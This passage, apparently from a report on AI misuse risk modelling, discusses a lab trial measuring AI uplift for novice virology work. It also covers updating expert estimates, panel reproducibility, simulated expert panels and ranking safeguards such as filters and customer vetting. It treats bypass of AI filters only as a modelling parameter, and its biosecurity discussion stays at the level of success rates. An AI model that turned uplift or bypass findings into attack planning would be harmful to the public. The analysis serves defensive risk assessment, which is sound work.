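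The AI models had often given wrong advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. If all 60 people had used the right pieces and method and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI group's success rate would have been about 32% instead of 16%. The 32% figure is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work. Even so, the estimate is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to newer models.

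Some recent tests have no human participants. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of one test in which the model carries out simulated laboratory work and another in which it predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. Such tests can show a model's knowledge or planning, but experts still have to estimate how much of it a novice could put into practice.

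### What a trial can and cannot measure

Experts who study real attacks never see how the same attackers would have done without AI. Random assignment solves this by creating two groups that differ, apart from chance, only in their access to AI. The Active Site trial also measured how well novices do without AI, which METR (2026) says had been a major point of disagreement. More than half of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, although people had expected it to require skills usually learned from a mentor.

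A trial measures only part of what a risk model needs. Active Site paid its participants to keep trying, so the result doesn't show how many people would want to start an epidemic or how long they would persist. Participants also had an equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy suspicious materials or hide from the police. The trial provides no information about deaths in an outbreak. Of the three technical barriers to bioterrorism by individuals that Righetti lists, the participants' work resembled only the second, making the virus in a laboratory. The other two are identifying a suitable virus and handling the practical side of an attack.

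Even for laboratory work, real attackers could succeed more or less often than the trial's participants. They might have months instead of 156 hours and might learn to use AI better than the participants, 40% of whom never uploaded a picture to it. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. But attackers would have to obtain their own equipment and combine the separate steps into one project, and the plasmid task was simpler than real ones. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect outside the laboratory.

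In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience for security, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. The cell culture result supports their warning. The low success rate for the three tasks together is evidence against it, but in the AI group this rate was partly due to wrong advice from AI, which is becoming less of an obstacle.

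Trials are also slow. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it ran. METR proposes running such trials about every six months and testing each new model on benchmarks in between. Expert estimates would still have to cover new models until the next trial, as well as everything a trial leaves out.

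### Updating an expert's estimate

How much a trial result should change an elicited parameter depends on how sure the expert was and how much data the trial produced. Suppose an expert expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, with a 90% interval from 10% to 47%. A beta distribution that fits this estimate carries about as much weight as a trial with 15 participants, four of whom succeeded. Adding the real trial's 77 participants and four successes gives eight successes out of 92. The new estimate is 8.7%, with a 90% interval from about 4% to 14%.

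That estimate applies to people like the participants, under the same conditions. If the parameter describes real attackers, the analyst should give the trial less weight. Counting each participant as a fifth of an observation would put the estimate at about 16%. Nobody can calculate the right discount from the trial itself, so experts would have to judge how closely the participants resemble attackers.

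The ratio between the two groups needs a separate update because the trial measured it much less precisely. Suppose the expert thought that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, give or take a factor of two. Combining this with the trial's 0.79 on a logarithmic scale, weighting each by its precision, gives a ratio of about 1.6. At the measured baseline of 6.6%, AI would then add about 4 percentage points to the success rate, compared with the 15 points implied by the median forecasts. The estimated benefit of a perfect safeguard would fall by almost three quarters for this kind of attacker and task. An analyst who used only the trial's ratio would conclude that the safeguard had no benefit.

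Righetti's bioterrorism model assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who complete a virus-laboratory procedure by 10 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the difference in the Active Site trial runs from −9 to +6 points, so the AI models of mid-2025 probably fell short of that increase. However, the trial's tasks, participants and time limit differed from those in Righetti's model. Righetti is also one of the trial's senior authors, so the trial is not an independent check on the model.

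Forecasters can also rely too heavily on a trial. After learning the result, Parry and colleagues' median respondent predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. Even if the true rate were 7%, chance would typically move the result for 77 people by about 3 percentage points. The 7% forecast also looks low now that newer models give better advice on assembling plasmids.

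The measured baseline of 6.6% should stay useful for longer, because it depends on novices, laboratories and ordinary websites, which change more slowly than AI models. Analysts could keep using it and ask experts for a new ratio whenever a much better model appears. They could give those experts the reanalysis as well as the trial's main result.

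## Whether a second panel gives the same numbers

When analysts ask a new group of experts for an uplift ratio after each model release, they need to know whether a changed answer reflects the new AI or just the new group. That depends on how reproducible the estimate is. An estimate is reproducible if an independent panel with the same question and evidence gives similar medians and ranges.

Two panels can give different numbers because they have different members or because their organisers use different protocols. A small change in the wording of a question can lead them to estimate different quantities. Analysts can also process identical answers differently, for example by reporting a mean instead of a median. The effect of membership is the easiest to calculate because it is partly due to chance.

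### How far the median of nine can move

SaferAI's ransomware panel had nine members. Suppose that the estimates of nine experts typically span two orders of magnitude, so that the highest is 100 times the lowest. If the logarithms of all experts' estimates follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of nine are about three standard deviations apart on average. This gives:

standard deviation of one expert's log₁₀ estimate = 2 / 3 ≈ 0.67

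standard deviation of the median of nine ≈ 0.41 × 0.67 ≈ 0.27

In 95% of panels, the median would then be within a factor of about 3.5 of the median for the whole profession. Two panels differ by more than that, because each has its own error:

| Medians of two panels differ by more than | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 44% |
| 3 times | 22% |
| 5 times | 7% |
| 10 times | 1% |

If the first panel estimates 30 ransomware groups, a second could easily estimate 15 or 60 even with an identical procedure. Panels of 36 experts instead of nine would reduce the factor of 3.5 to about 1.9. The mean of nine such estimates is less stable than the median because one very high answer can dominate it, and its standard error is about as large as the mean.

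Organisers can also use a rule that doesn't assume the answers follow a bell curve. If they choose nine experts at random, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest answer has a 96% chance of containing the median answer across the profession. Real panels are usually convenience samples, so two panels could differ by more than these calculations suggest.

### Two earthquake studies

The best-documented disagreement between panels comes from American nuclear regulation. In the mid-1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, separately had experts estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, later reported that the two studies ranked the sites in about the same order, but that their mean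 estimates of the annual probability of strong shaking differed by orders of magnitude, with Livermore's consistently higher. The medians differed much less. Livermore's distributions were wider, which raised its means more than its medians.

Livermore first traced the gap to three technical choices. The studies had used different minimum earthquake sizes and different models of how the ground shakes, and only Livermore had corrected for local site conditions. These choices explained why the results differed, but not why competent specialists with similar data had chosen such different inputs. Livermore later found that the underlying cause was how the two studies had obtained their experts' answers. When the researchers took this into account, the gap shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors.

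This suggests that the protocol mattered much more than who was on the panels. The evidence is slightly weaker than a planned experiment would provide, because the researchers looked for the cause after they knew both results.

The government and EPRI then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to write better procedures. One requirement was that organisations applying the method independently should get comparable results. In the committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded that differences between such studies came more from procedure than from technical matters.

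For the most complex issues, the committee wanted a facilitator to lead the experts as a team, instead of collecting their separate answers and averaging them. Each expert first evaluates the defensible views, then advises the facilitator on how to represent the whole technical community. The panel does not have to reach a consensus. The facilitator tries to create conditions in which equal weights are fair, but can give less weight to an outlier who would otherwise determine the result. Independent reviewers follow the work while the organisers can still correct mistakes.

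Budnitz and colleagues defined four levels of study and reserved the full panel for the highest. They thought a single person or small team could gather and weigh the evidence on most issues.

Two panels that try to describe the beliefs of the same community should agree more closely than two panels whose members report their own. If the community is wrong, however, both panels will reproduce its error. The approach is also harder to apply to AI misuse, because the panels might define the community differently. One might include only people who have worked on attacks with AI, and the other anyone in cybersecurity.

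### Two groups in one workshop

Nobody appears to have published estimates of the same safeguard parameter from two independent human panels, including for the bypass probability and the share of AI-added risk that a filter removes.

The closest equivalent for uplift is SaferAI's malware workshop of March 2025, in which two groups followed the same process with the same materials. The groups' mean answers differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the five questions.

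The members of each group agreed closely with one another, but their agreement was a poor guide to what another group would answer. For the hardest task, the final answers in group A ranged from 70% to 75%, while both members of group B answered 38%.

The individual answers that Murray and colleagues published also show when the gap appeared. For the hardest task, it was already 32 points before the groups discussed that task. For the second hardest, it grew from 18 points to 25 during the discussion. But the first answers to these tasks were not independent, because the groups had already discussed the easier ones. One member of group B explained a first answer by saying that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a task was to whether it resembled a real network.

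By the end, the groups had different members and also interpreted the evidence differently. To separate the two effects, organisers would have to collect everyone's first answers to all the tasks before any discussion. With five people left, even that would have given only a rough idea of the effect of membership.

### Two surveys that both gave 0.3%

The median risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% in two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, the 2025 biorisk study and the later survey about the laboratory trial. This agreement seems at first to be a successful replication.

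The two panels answered different questions, though. In the first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, while Parry and colleagues also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The broader definition makes the event at least as likely, so if the second panel had the same beliefs as the first, it should have given an equal or higher probability.

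The groups also differed. The first 0.3% comes from 46 experts, and the second comes from 77 people, 30 of them superforecasters. In its accounts, the institute does not say whether anyone took part in both surveys. Some respondents to the second may have known the first result, since the institute had already published it.

Even if the two surveys had used identical questions and had no members in common, an exact match would have been partly luck. The middle half of the later survey's answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. If those answers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, another 77 similar people could easily have produced a median anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%. Only the first survey covered AI safeguards and DNA screening, so the 0.4% forecast with both measures in place comes from a single panel.

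### Simulated panels

Repeating an elicitation with language models is cheap. Lorenz and Fritz reran SaferAI's ransomware study with five experts simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rerun took 11 minutes and cost about $11.

SaferAI had itself compared the human estimates with those of five simulated experts, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower, so the human panel's estimate of how much AI increases total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

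The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds because both panels saw the same baseline values, which were already at least 50% for the technical steps. Adding a few percentage points to each baseline might have come fairly close too.

The answers also depend heavily on the language model. Lorenz and Fritz compared GPT-5.1 with Claude Opus 4.1, another 2025 model. These are the final medians for an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark task:

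| | Baseline without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two medians gives about 12,000 attempts a year for the human panel, 8,400 for the panel simulated with GPT-5.1 and 158,000 for the one simulated with Opus 4.1. The two simulated panels gave similar reasons, such as police pressure and a saturated market, so these do not explain the gap between their estimates.

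Giving the simulated experts different professions adds little variety, so five personas on one language model are closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel of five. In the first round, different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of the group's answers, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, and the difference between language models fell only to 4.4.

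This also explains why a simulated panel's narrow spread is a poor guide to its uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and at the disagreement between language models. Human panels also narrow between rounds, and by Lorenz and Fritz's measure the spread of SaferAI's panel fell by about a quarter.

### Repeating the ice-sheet study

Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to rerun a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to sea levels. For 2050 with strong warming, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both gave a median of about 65 millimetres, while the human median was 120, so the models' agreement with each other did not mean that a human panel would agree with them. For 2300, the two models differed by a factor of 2.6.

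The researchers then gave GPT-5.1 measurements made after the original study, and its median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. With a new human panel, both the new evidence and the new members could have changed the estimates. A simulated panel can keep the same personas, instructions and language model, which makes it easier to see what the evidence changed. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the estimates should have fallen by that much.

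### An ambiguous ransom

The ambiguous question that Lorenz and Fritz found in the ransomware study was about the size of the ransom. In its worksheet, SaferAI stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000, then asked for the average ransom across successful attacks. An expert could start from $550,000, the average among victims who pay, or from $165,000 (30% of $550,000), the average across all victims.

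The human panel used the first reading, but four of the five simulated experts on each language model used the second. The risk model needs the first reading because it already includes the chance that a victim pays. Using $165,000 would double-count the victims who refuse to pay and make the estimated ransom 70% too low. The largest gap in SaferAI's own comparison is also 70%. This may be a coincidence, but it would be worth checking whether SaferAI's simulated experts misread the same question.

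Discussion made the error worse in the Opus 4.1 panel. The one simulated expert that read the question correctly started at $575,000, then cut its estimate to $275,000 because its answer was an outlier. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the question with clearer wording, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

A second human panel could make the same mistake. Its median would then be less than a third of the first panel's, even if both panels had identical beliefs about ransomware.

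### What agreement with humans is worth

In the rerun of the March 2025 workshop, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of group A's on average, which is closer to group A's than group B's were. If only group B had met, the same estimates would have differed from the human panel's by at least 11 points. Whether the simulation counts as a success therefore depends on which group it is compared with, and neither group is known to be right.

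Simulated and human experts also share many sources. They receive the same briefing, and language models learn from text written by specialists. Before the Active Site trial, most forecasters expected AI to help novices more than it did. A language model trained on text by people with the same expectation might well have made the same error, and its agreement with the forecasters would have looked like confirmation.

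Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues found the correlation between simulated and human estimates promising. They wanted simulated experts to go through a structured process such as Delphi, as human experts do. This would make the procedure easier to repeat and inspect, but it would not make the simulated estimates more independent of the human ones.

Disagreement may be more useful than agreement because it can expose a badly worded question. Before approaching human experts, organisers could put a draft question about a filter to several language models and, if the answers split into clusters, read the reasons given for each. This would cost a few dollars and might have caught the ransom problem.

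Two separate panels of nine people could then each estimate the same few important parameters, starting with the bypass probability. If the answers within each panel span a hundredfold range, chance alone could make the medians differ by a factor of up to about six. A larger gap would be a reason to check whether both panels understood the question the same way.

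## Whether the numbers can rank safeguards

If chance alone can make two careful panels differ by a factor of six on a bypass probability, a developer shouldn't trust a claim that a filter prevents exactly $48 million of damage a year. But a developer who can afford only one of two safeguards may just need to know which works better, and unreliable estimates are sometimes good enough to determine that.

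### Errors that cancel

Suppose two filters protect the same AI model against the same attackers. The remaining risk with each filter is the unprotected risk multiplied by the fraction that the filter fails to remove. If a panel has overestimated the number of attackers a hundredfold, both results are a hundred times too high, but the error doesn't change their order. Errors about the steps of an attack can cancel in the same way. If an attack succeeds only when every step succeeds, halving the chance of any one step halves the risk, even if the estimates for the other steps are badly wrong.

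The two American earthquake studies ranked nuclear sites in about the same order despite very different mean estimates, so a regulator deciding which plants to examine first would have got much the same list from either. This is encouraging, but both studies ranked sites by a single hazard, so an error about how the ground shakes would probably have affected many sites in a similar way. Safeguards can work in very different ways, and when they do, fewer errors cancel out in the comparison.

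### Errors that change the order

In an invented example, a filter stops 80% of attacks by individuals and 10% of attacks by states. Better protection against theft of the model's files stops 10% of attacks by individuals and 50% of attacks by states. If individuals cause $70 million of damage a year and states $30 million, the filter prevents $59 million and the theft protection $22 million. But if the panel has overestimated the number of individual attackers tenfold, individuals cause only $7 million, so the filter prevents $8.6 million and the theft protection $15.7 million. The filter prevents more damage than the theft protection only if individuals cause more than about 36% of the total.

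That share can be hard to agree on. In the worm study, the experts, the superforecasters, and Halstead and Righetti themselves disagreed substantially about which attackers would cause the damage, especially once AI could help build elite exploits.

The ranking of safeguards can also depend on how much of the risk AI adds. Suppose a filter removes 80% of the risk that AI adds, while DNA screening removes 60% of all risk. With the medians from the 2025 biorisk survey (0.3% overall and 1.25% with the influenza ability), the filter would remove 0.76 percentage points and screening 0.75. If the risk without AI's help were 0.4% instead of 0.3%, screening would remove more than the filter.

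Alternative routes into a network cause a similar problem. If phishing works 90% of the time and exploiting software flaws works 20% of the time, independently, an attacker who tries both has a 92% chance of getting in. Halving the success rate of phishing lowers that chance to 56%, while halving the success rate for software flaws lowers it only to 91%. A panel that swapped the two rates would therefore choose the less effective safeguard.

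An error that cancels when safeguards are compared only by how much risk they prevent can matter again when their costs are included. Suppose one filter leaves 40% of the risk, another leaves 50%, and the better one costs $10 million a year more. The better filter prevents an extra 10% of the unprotected risk, so it is worth the extra money only if that risk is above $100 million a year. To judge that, the developer needs to know roughly how many attackers there are.

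### How sure the order is

Even when the unprotected risk cancels, the shares that remain are uncertain. Suppose filter A leaves 40% of the risk and filter B leaves 50%, and each figure has a 90% interval that extends a factor of 2 in either direction. If both shares have lognormal distributions, their logarithms each have a standard deviation of ln(2) / 1.645, or 0.42. With a correlation ρ between the errors:

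P(A is better) = Φ(ln(50 / 40) / (0.42 × √(2 − 2ρ)))

Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The table also shows how many times larger B's remaining share would have to be for A to be better with 95% probability.

| Correlation between the errors | Chance that A is better | Ratio needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.55 |
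| 0.9 | 88% | 1.36 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 1.25 |

If the errors are independent, the probability that A is better is only 65%. If B leaves 50% of the risk, A would have to leave about 19% for the developer to be 95% sure that A is better.

Positive correlation helps in ranking two filters because a surprise then affects both. If both use the same language model to spot harmful requests, a trick that gets past one will probably get past the other. A filter and a customer identity check have less in common, so their errors are probably closer to independent.

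Organisers can estimate the correlation by asking experts, "If A leaves more risk than your median estimate, how likely is B to do so too?" Under the Gaussian copula described earlier, an answer of 80% gives a correlation of about 0.81. An expert would have to answer 90% for the order of A and B to be 95% certain, which is a strong claim about two products whose weaknesses nobody has fully explored.

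Correlation between errors helps less in ranking two safeguards if one is much more uncertain than the other. Suppose a new safeguard leaves 4% of the risk, uncertain by a factor of 4, and a well-tested one leaves 5%, uncertain by a factor of 2. Even with perfectly correlated errors, the new one has only a 70% chance of being better. But it leaves more risk on average, 5.7% compared with 5.5%, because its wider uncertainty includes worse failures.

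### Ranking within each expert

Organisers first need to get comparable answers from each expert. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes three attempts at a survey on the risk that AI persuasion undermines human control. Participants took too long to estimate every variable in the risk model and found it hard to reason in such detail. When they were asked for one overall judgement, they had too much to consider at once, and the researchers couldn't tell which factors drove the rankings. A version between these extremes worked better. A survey on safeguards could reasonably compromise by asking what share of the risk from each type of attacker would remain with each safeguard.

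Organisers should then rank the options separately for each expert before combining anything. An expert who is pessimistic about attackers will be pessimistic with either safeguard in place, so this comparison removes much of the disagreement about the level of risk. In this invented panel, the experts estimate the annual probability of a catastrophe:

| Expert | With the filter | With customer vetting | Prefers |
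|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.02% | Filter |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.05% | Filter |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.12% | Filter |
| 4 | 0.30% | 0.40% | Filter |
| 5 | 6.00% | 4.00% | Vetting |
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | Filter |
| Mean | 1.29% | 0.92% | Vetting |

Four of the five experts prefer the filter, which also ranks first by the median and the logarithmic pool, but vetting ranks first by the mean. The ranking by the mean could still be correct, because if expert 5 is right, choosing the filter is a far worse mistake than choosing vetting would be if any of the others is right. A report on this panel should therefore say that the experts preferred the filter four to one, and that the dissenter is the only one who thinks the risk is large.

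If all five experts had preferred the filter, all of these pooling rules would have favoured it too, whatever weights the experts were given. A unanimous ranking is therefore much more robust than any of the numbers it is based on.

Most of a small panel of experts can easily agree by luck. If nine experts chose at random between two options, at least seven would agree 18% of the time and at least eight would agree 4% of the time. Experts who have read the same reports may also share a mistake, so even unanimous agreement would show only what such experts think.

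### Finding what could reverse the order

After counting preferences, analysts can recalculate the result with different pooling rules and correlations. They should evaluate both safeguards on the same simulated draws, so each comparison uses the same expert, attackers and damage.

The next step is to vary each parameter across its plausible range and note where the ranking changes. In the example with the filter and the theft protection, the filter ranks first unless the individuals' share of the damage falls below 36%. If every expert puts that share between 50% and 90%, the filter stays ahead. If their answers run from 20% to 90%, better evidence about who attacks would be more useful than another round of questions about the filter.

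In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest studying the parameters whose uncertainty contributes most to the upper bound on total risk, or those where expert disagreement has the most influence. They expect quantities such as the number of attackers will often come first. This approach is sensible for estimating total risk but could be a poor guide for ranking safeguards. The number of attackers could cause most of the uncertainty about total risk without affecting the order of two filters. To rank safeguards, analysts should test which parameters change the difference between the options.

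As a related check, Jackson and colleagues suggest testing whether the inputs to a risk model keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. A stable order shows that the model is coherent, though they note that it doesn't show the model is accurate.

Analysts can also calculate how much it would be worth to know which safeguard is better. If the errors are independent, a developer who chooses filter A over filter B has a 35% chance of being wrong. Averaged over all cases, including those where A is the right choice, the possible mistake adds an expected loss of about 7% of the unprotected risk. If that risk is $80 million a year, a red-team test that identified the better filter would be worth up to about $5.5 million a year. The test would be worth nothing if no plausible result could change the developer's choice.

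### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A large recent elicitation ranked AI risks instead of safeguards. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses within five years.

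They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address them. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
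| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are too close together to rank these five. The chances of catastrophe differ more, and some of those differences could be real even though all five intervals overlap. If the estimates are treated as independent, the gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The gaps among the top four are all smaller than 1.5 standard errors. The intervals mostly reflect which experts took part, so they don't measure whether the experts are right.

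The choice of measure also matters. Each level of financial loss is roughly a hundred times larger than the one below, so averaging scores from 1 to 5 gives catastrophes much less weight than averaging the damage would. False information is only 0.05 points below dangerous capabilities on mean severity, but is about 40% less likely to cause a catastrophe.

Experts rated only risks in their own areas of expertise, so a different group of 34 to 163 people rated each risk. A risk may rank high partly because its specialists are more prone to worry. When Saeri and colleagues let everyone choose their top three concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th, compared with 20th by severity. The data are public, so other researchers could compare two risks using only the people who rated both.

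The comparison between the scenarios is much firmer because the same people rated both. Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points, and every fall was statistically significant. Changes of this size are easy to detect within each rater, but differences between raters can hide a similar gap between two risks. Experts would be expected to predict some benefit from efforts to reduce risk, but the greater sensitivity of within-rater comparisons is a strong argument for having the same experts rate every safeguard being compared.

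MIT's *Delphi findings*, an interactive page on the results, ranks the risks by how much the mitigations reduce mean severity. This order doesn't establish where safeguards work best. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations brief, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Risks that start higher also have more room to fall. The chance of catastrophe drops by about 10 percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, but that is a relative reduction of 44% for the first and 58% for the second.

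The study did not assess which mitigations would work, and Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study for that. Such a study should describe each safeguard precisely and have every expert rate all the options. If experts rated only the safeguards they knew best, a filter could rank above customer vetting because filter specialists are more optimistic about filters than vetting specialists are about vetting.

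One policy conclusion in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* depends on the level of risk rather than the ranking. The paper argues for substantial mitigations because most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Saeri and colleagues say their estimates broadly agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. If every estimate were ten times too high, the 10% would become 1%, but the order of the risks would stay the same.

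### Do the numbers lend false precision?

Researchers who publish such estimates are often cautious about them. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions for now, but offer comparisons within and between their risk models as a proof of concept. For example, their results suggest that AI helps attackers most with three of 14 tactics, so a defender could start with those: getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

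Even these comparisons depend on errors being similar across the things compared. SaferAI's simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human panel's but often gave significantly lower estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers. If the humans were right, a ranking based on the simulated answers would undervalue safeguards that keep new attackers out relative to those that make each attack harder.

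Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) call their figures "order-of-magnitude guides". They try to avoid false precision by giving wide intervals and comparing their model with direct estimates of the total risk. They still think explicit numbers are better than intuition alone. But figures this rough cannot show that a safeguard that leaves 40% of the risk is better than one that leaves 50%, unless the two estimates share most of their error. They say it is unclear which of the two release policies in their survey is better, partly because nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

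Precise-looking figures can mislead readers even when researchers add warnings. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantitative models, warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give numbers too much weight even when their accuracy is doubtful. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues worried that very detailed models could give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

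*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts have not anticipated many of the possible catastrophes and so cannot assign probabilities to them. It still proposes a numerical remedy, in which one group would write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters would independently estimate their probability and cost.

Jackson and colleagues think a model that covers only some scenarios can still be valuable for comparing interventions. This seems too optimistic if the missing scenarios favour one intervention. A filter trained to block known virus-making questions may look better than account monitoring in a model of known attacks, but monitoring might also catch someone attempting an attack that the modellers never considered.

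Replacing the numbers with words would not solve these problems. Someone who rates a filter "highly effective" and customer vetting "moderately effective" has also made assumptions about who attacks and how persistent they are, but nobody else can see them. Verbal ratings can also leave unclear what is being rated. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that harm may be very unlikely in any single interaction with an AI system but likely to occur at least once in a year. One person could therefore call a risk "low" and another call it "high" even though they agree on how likely the harm is.

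Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If consistently measured losses show no effect, the model probably needs correcting, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

The critics' case is strongest against reports that give only a ranked list or a single figure. Writing "The filter prevents $59 million a year and the theft protection $22 million" encourages readers to trust the amounts. It would be more useful to write, "Seven of nine experts prefer the filter, but theft protection is better if individuals cause less than about 36% of the damage." The 36% is also a precise number, but it lets readers see that the ranking depends on an assumption they can question, the share of damage caused by individuals.
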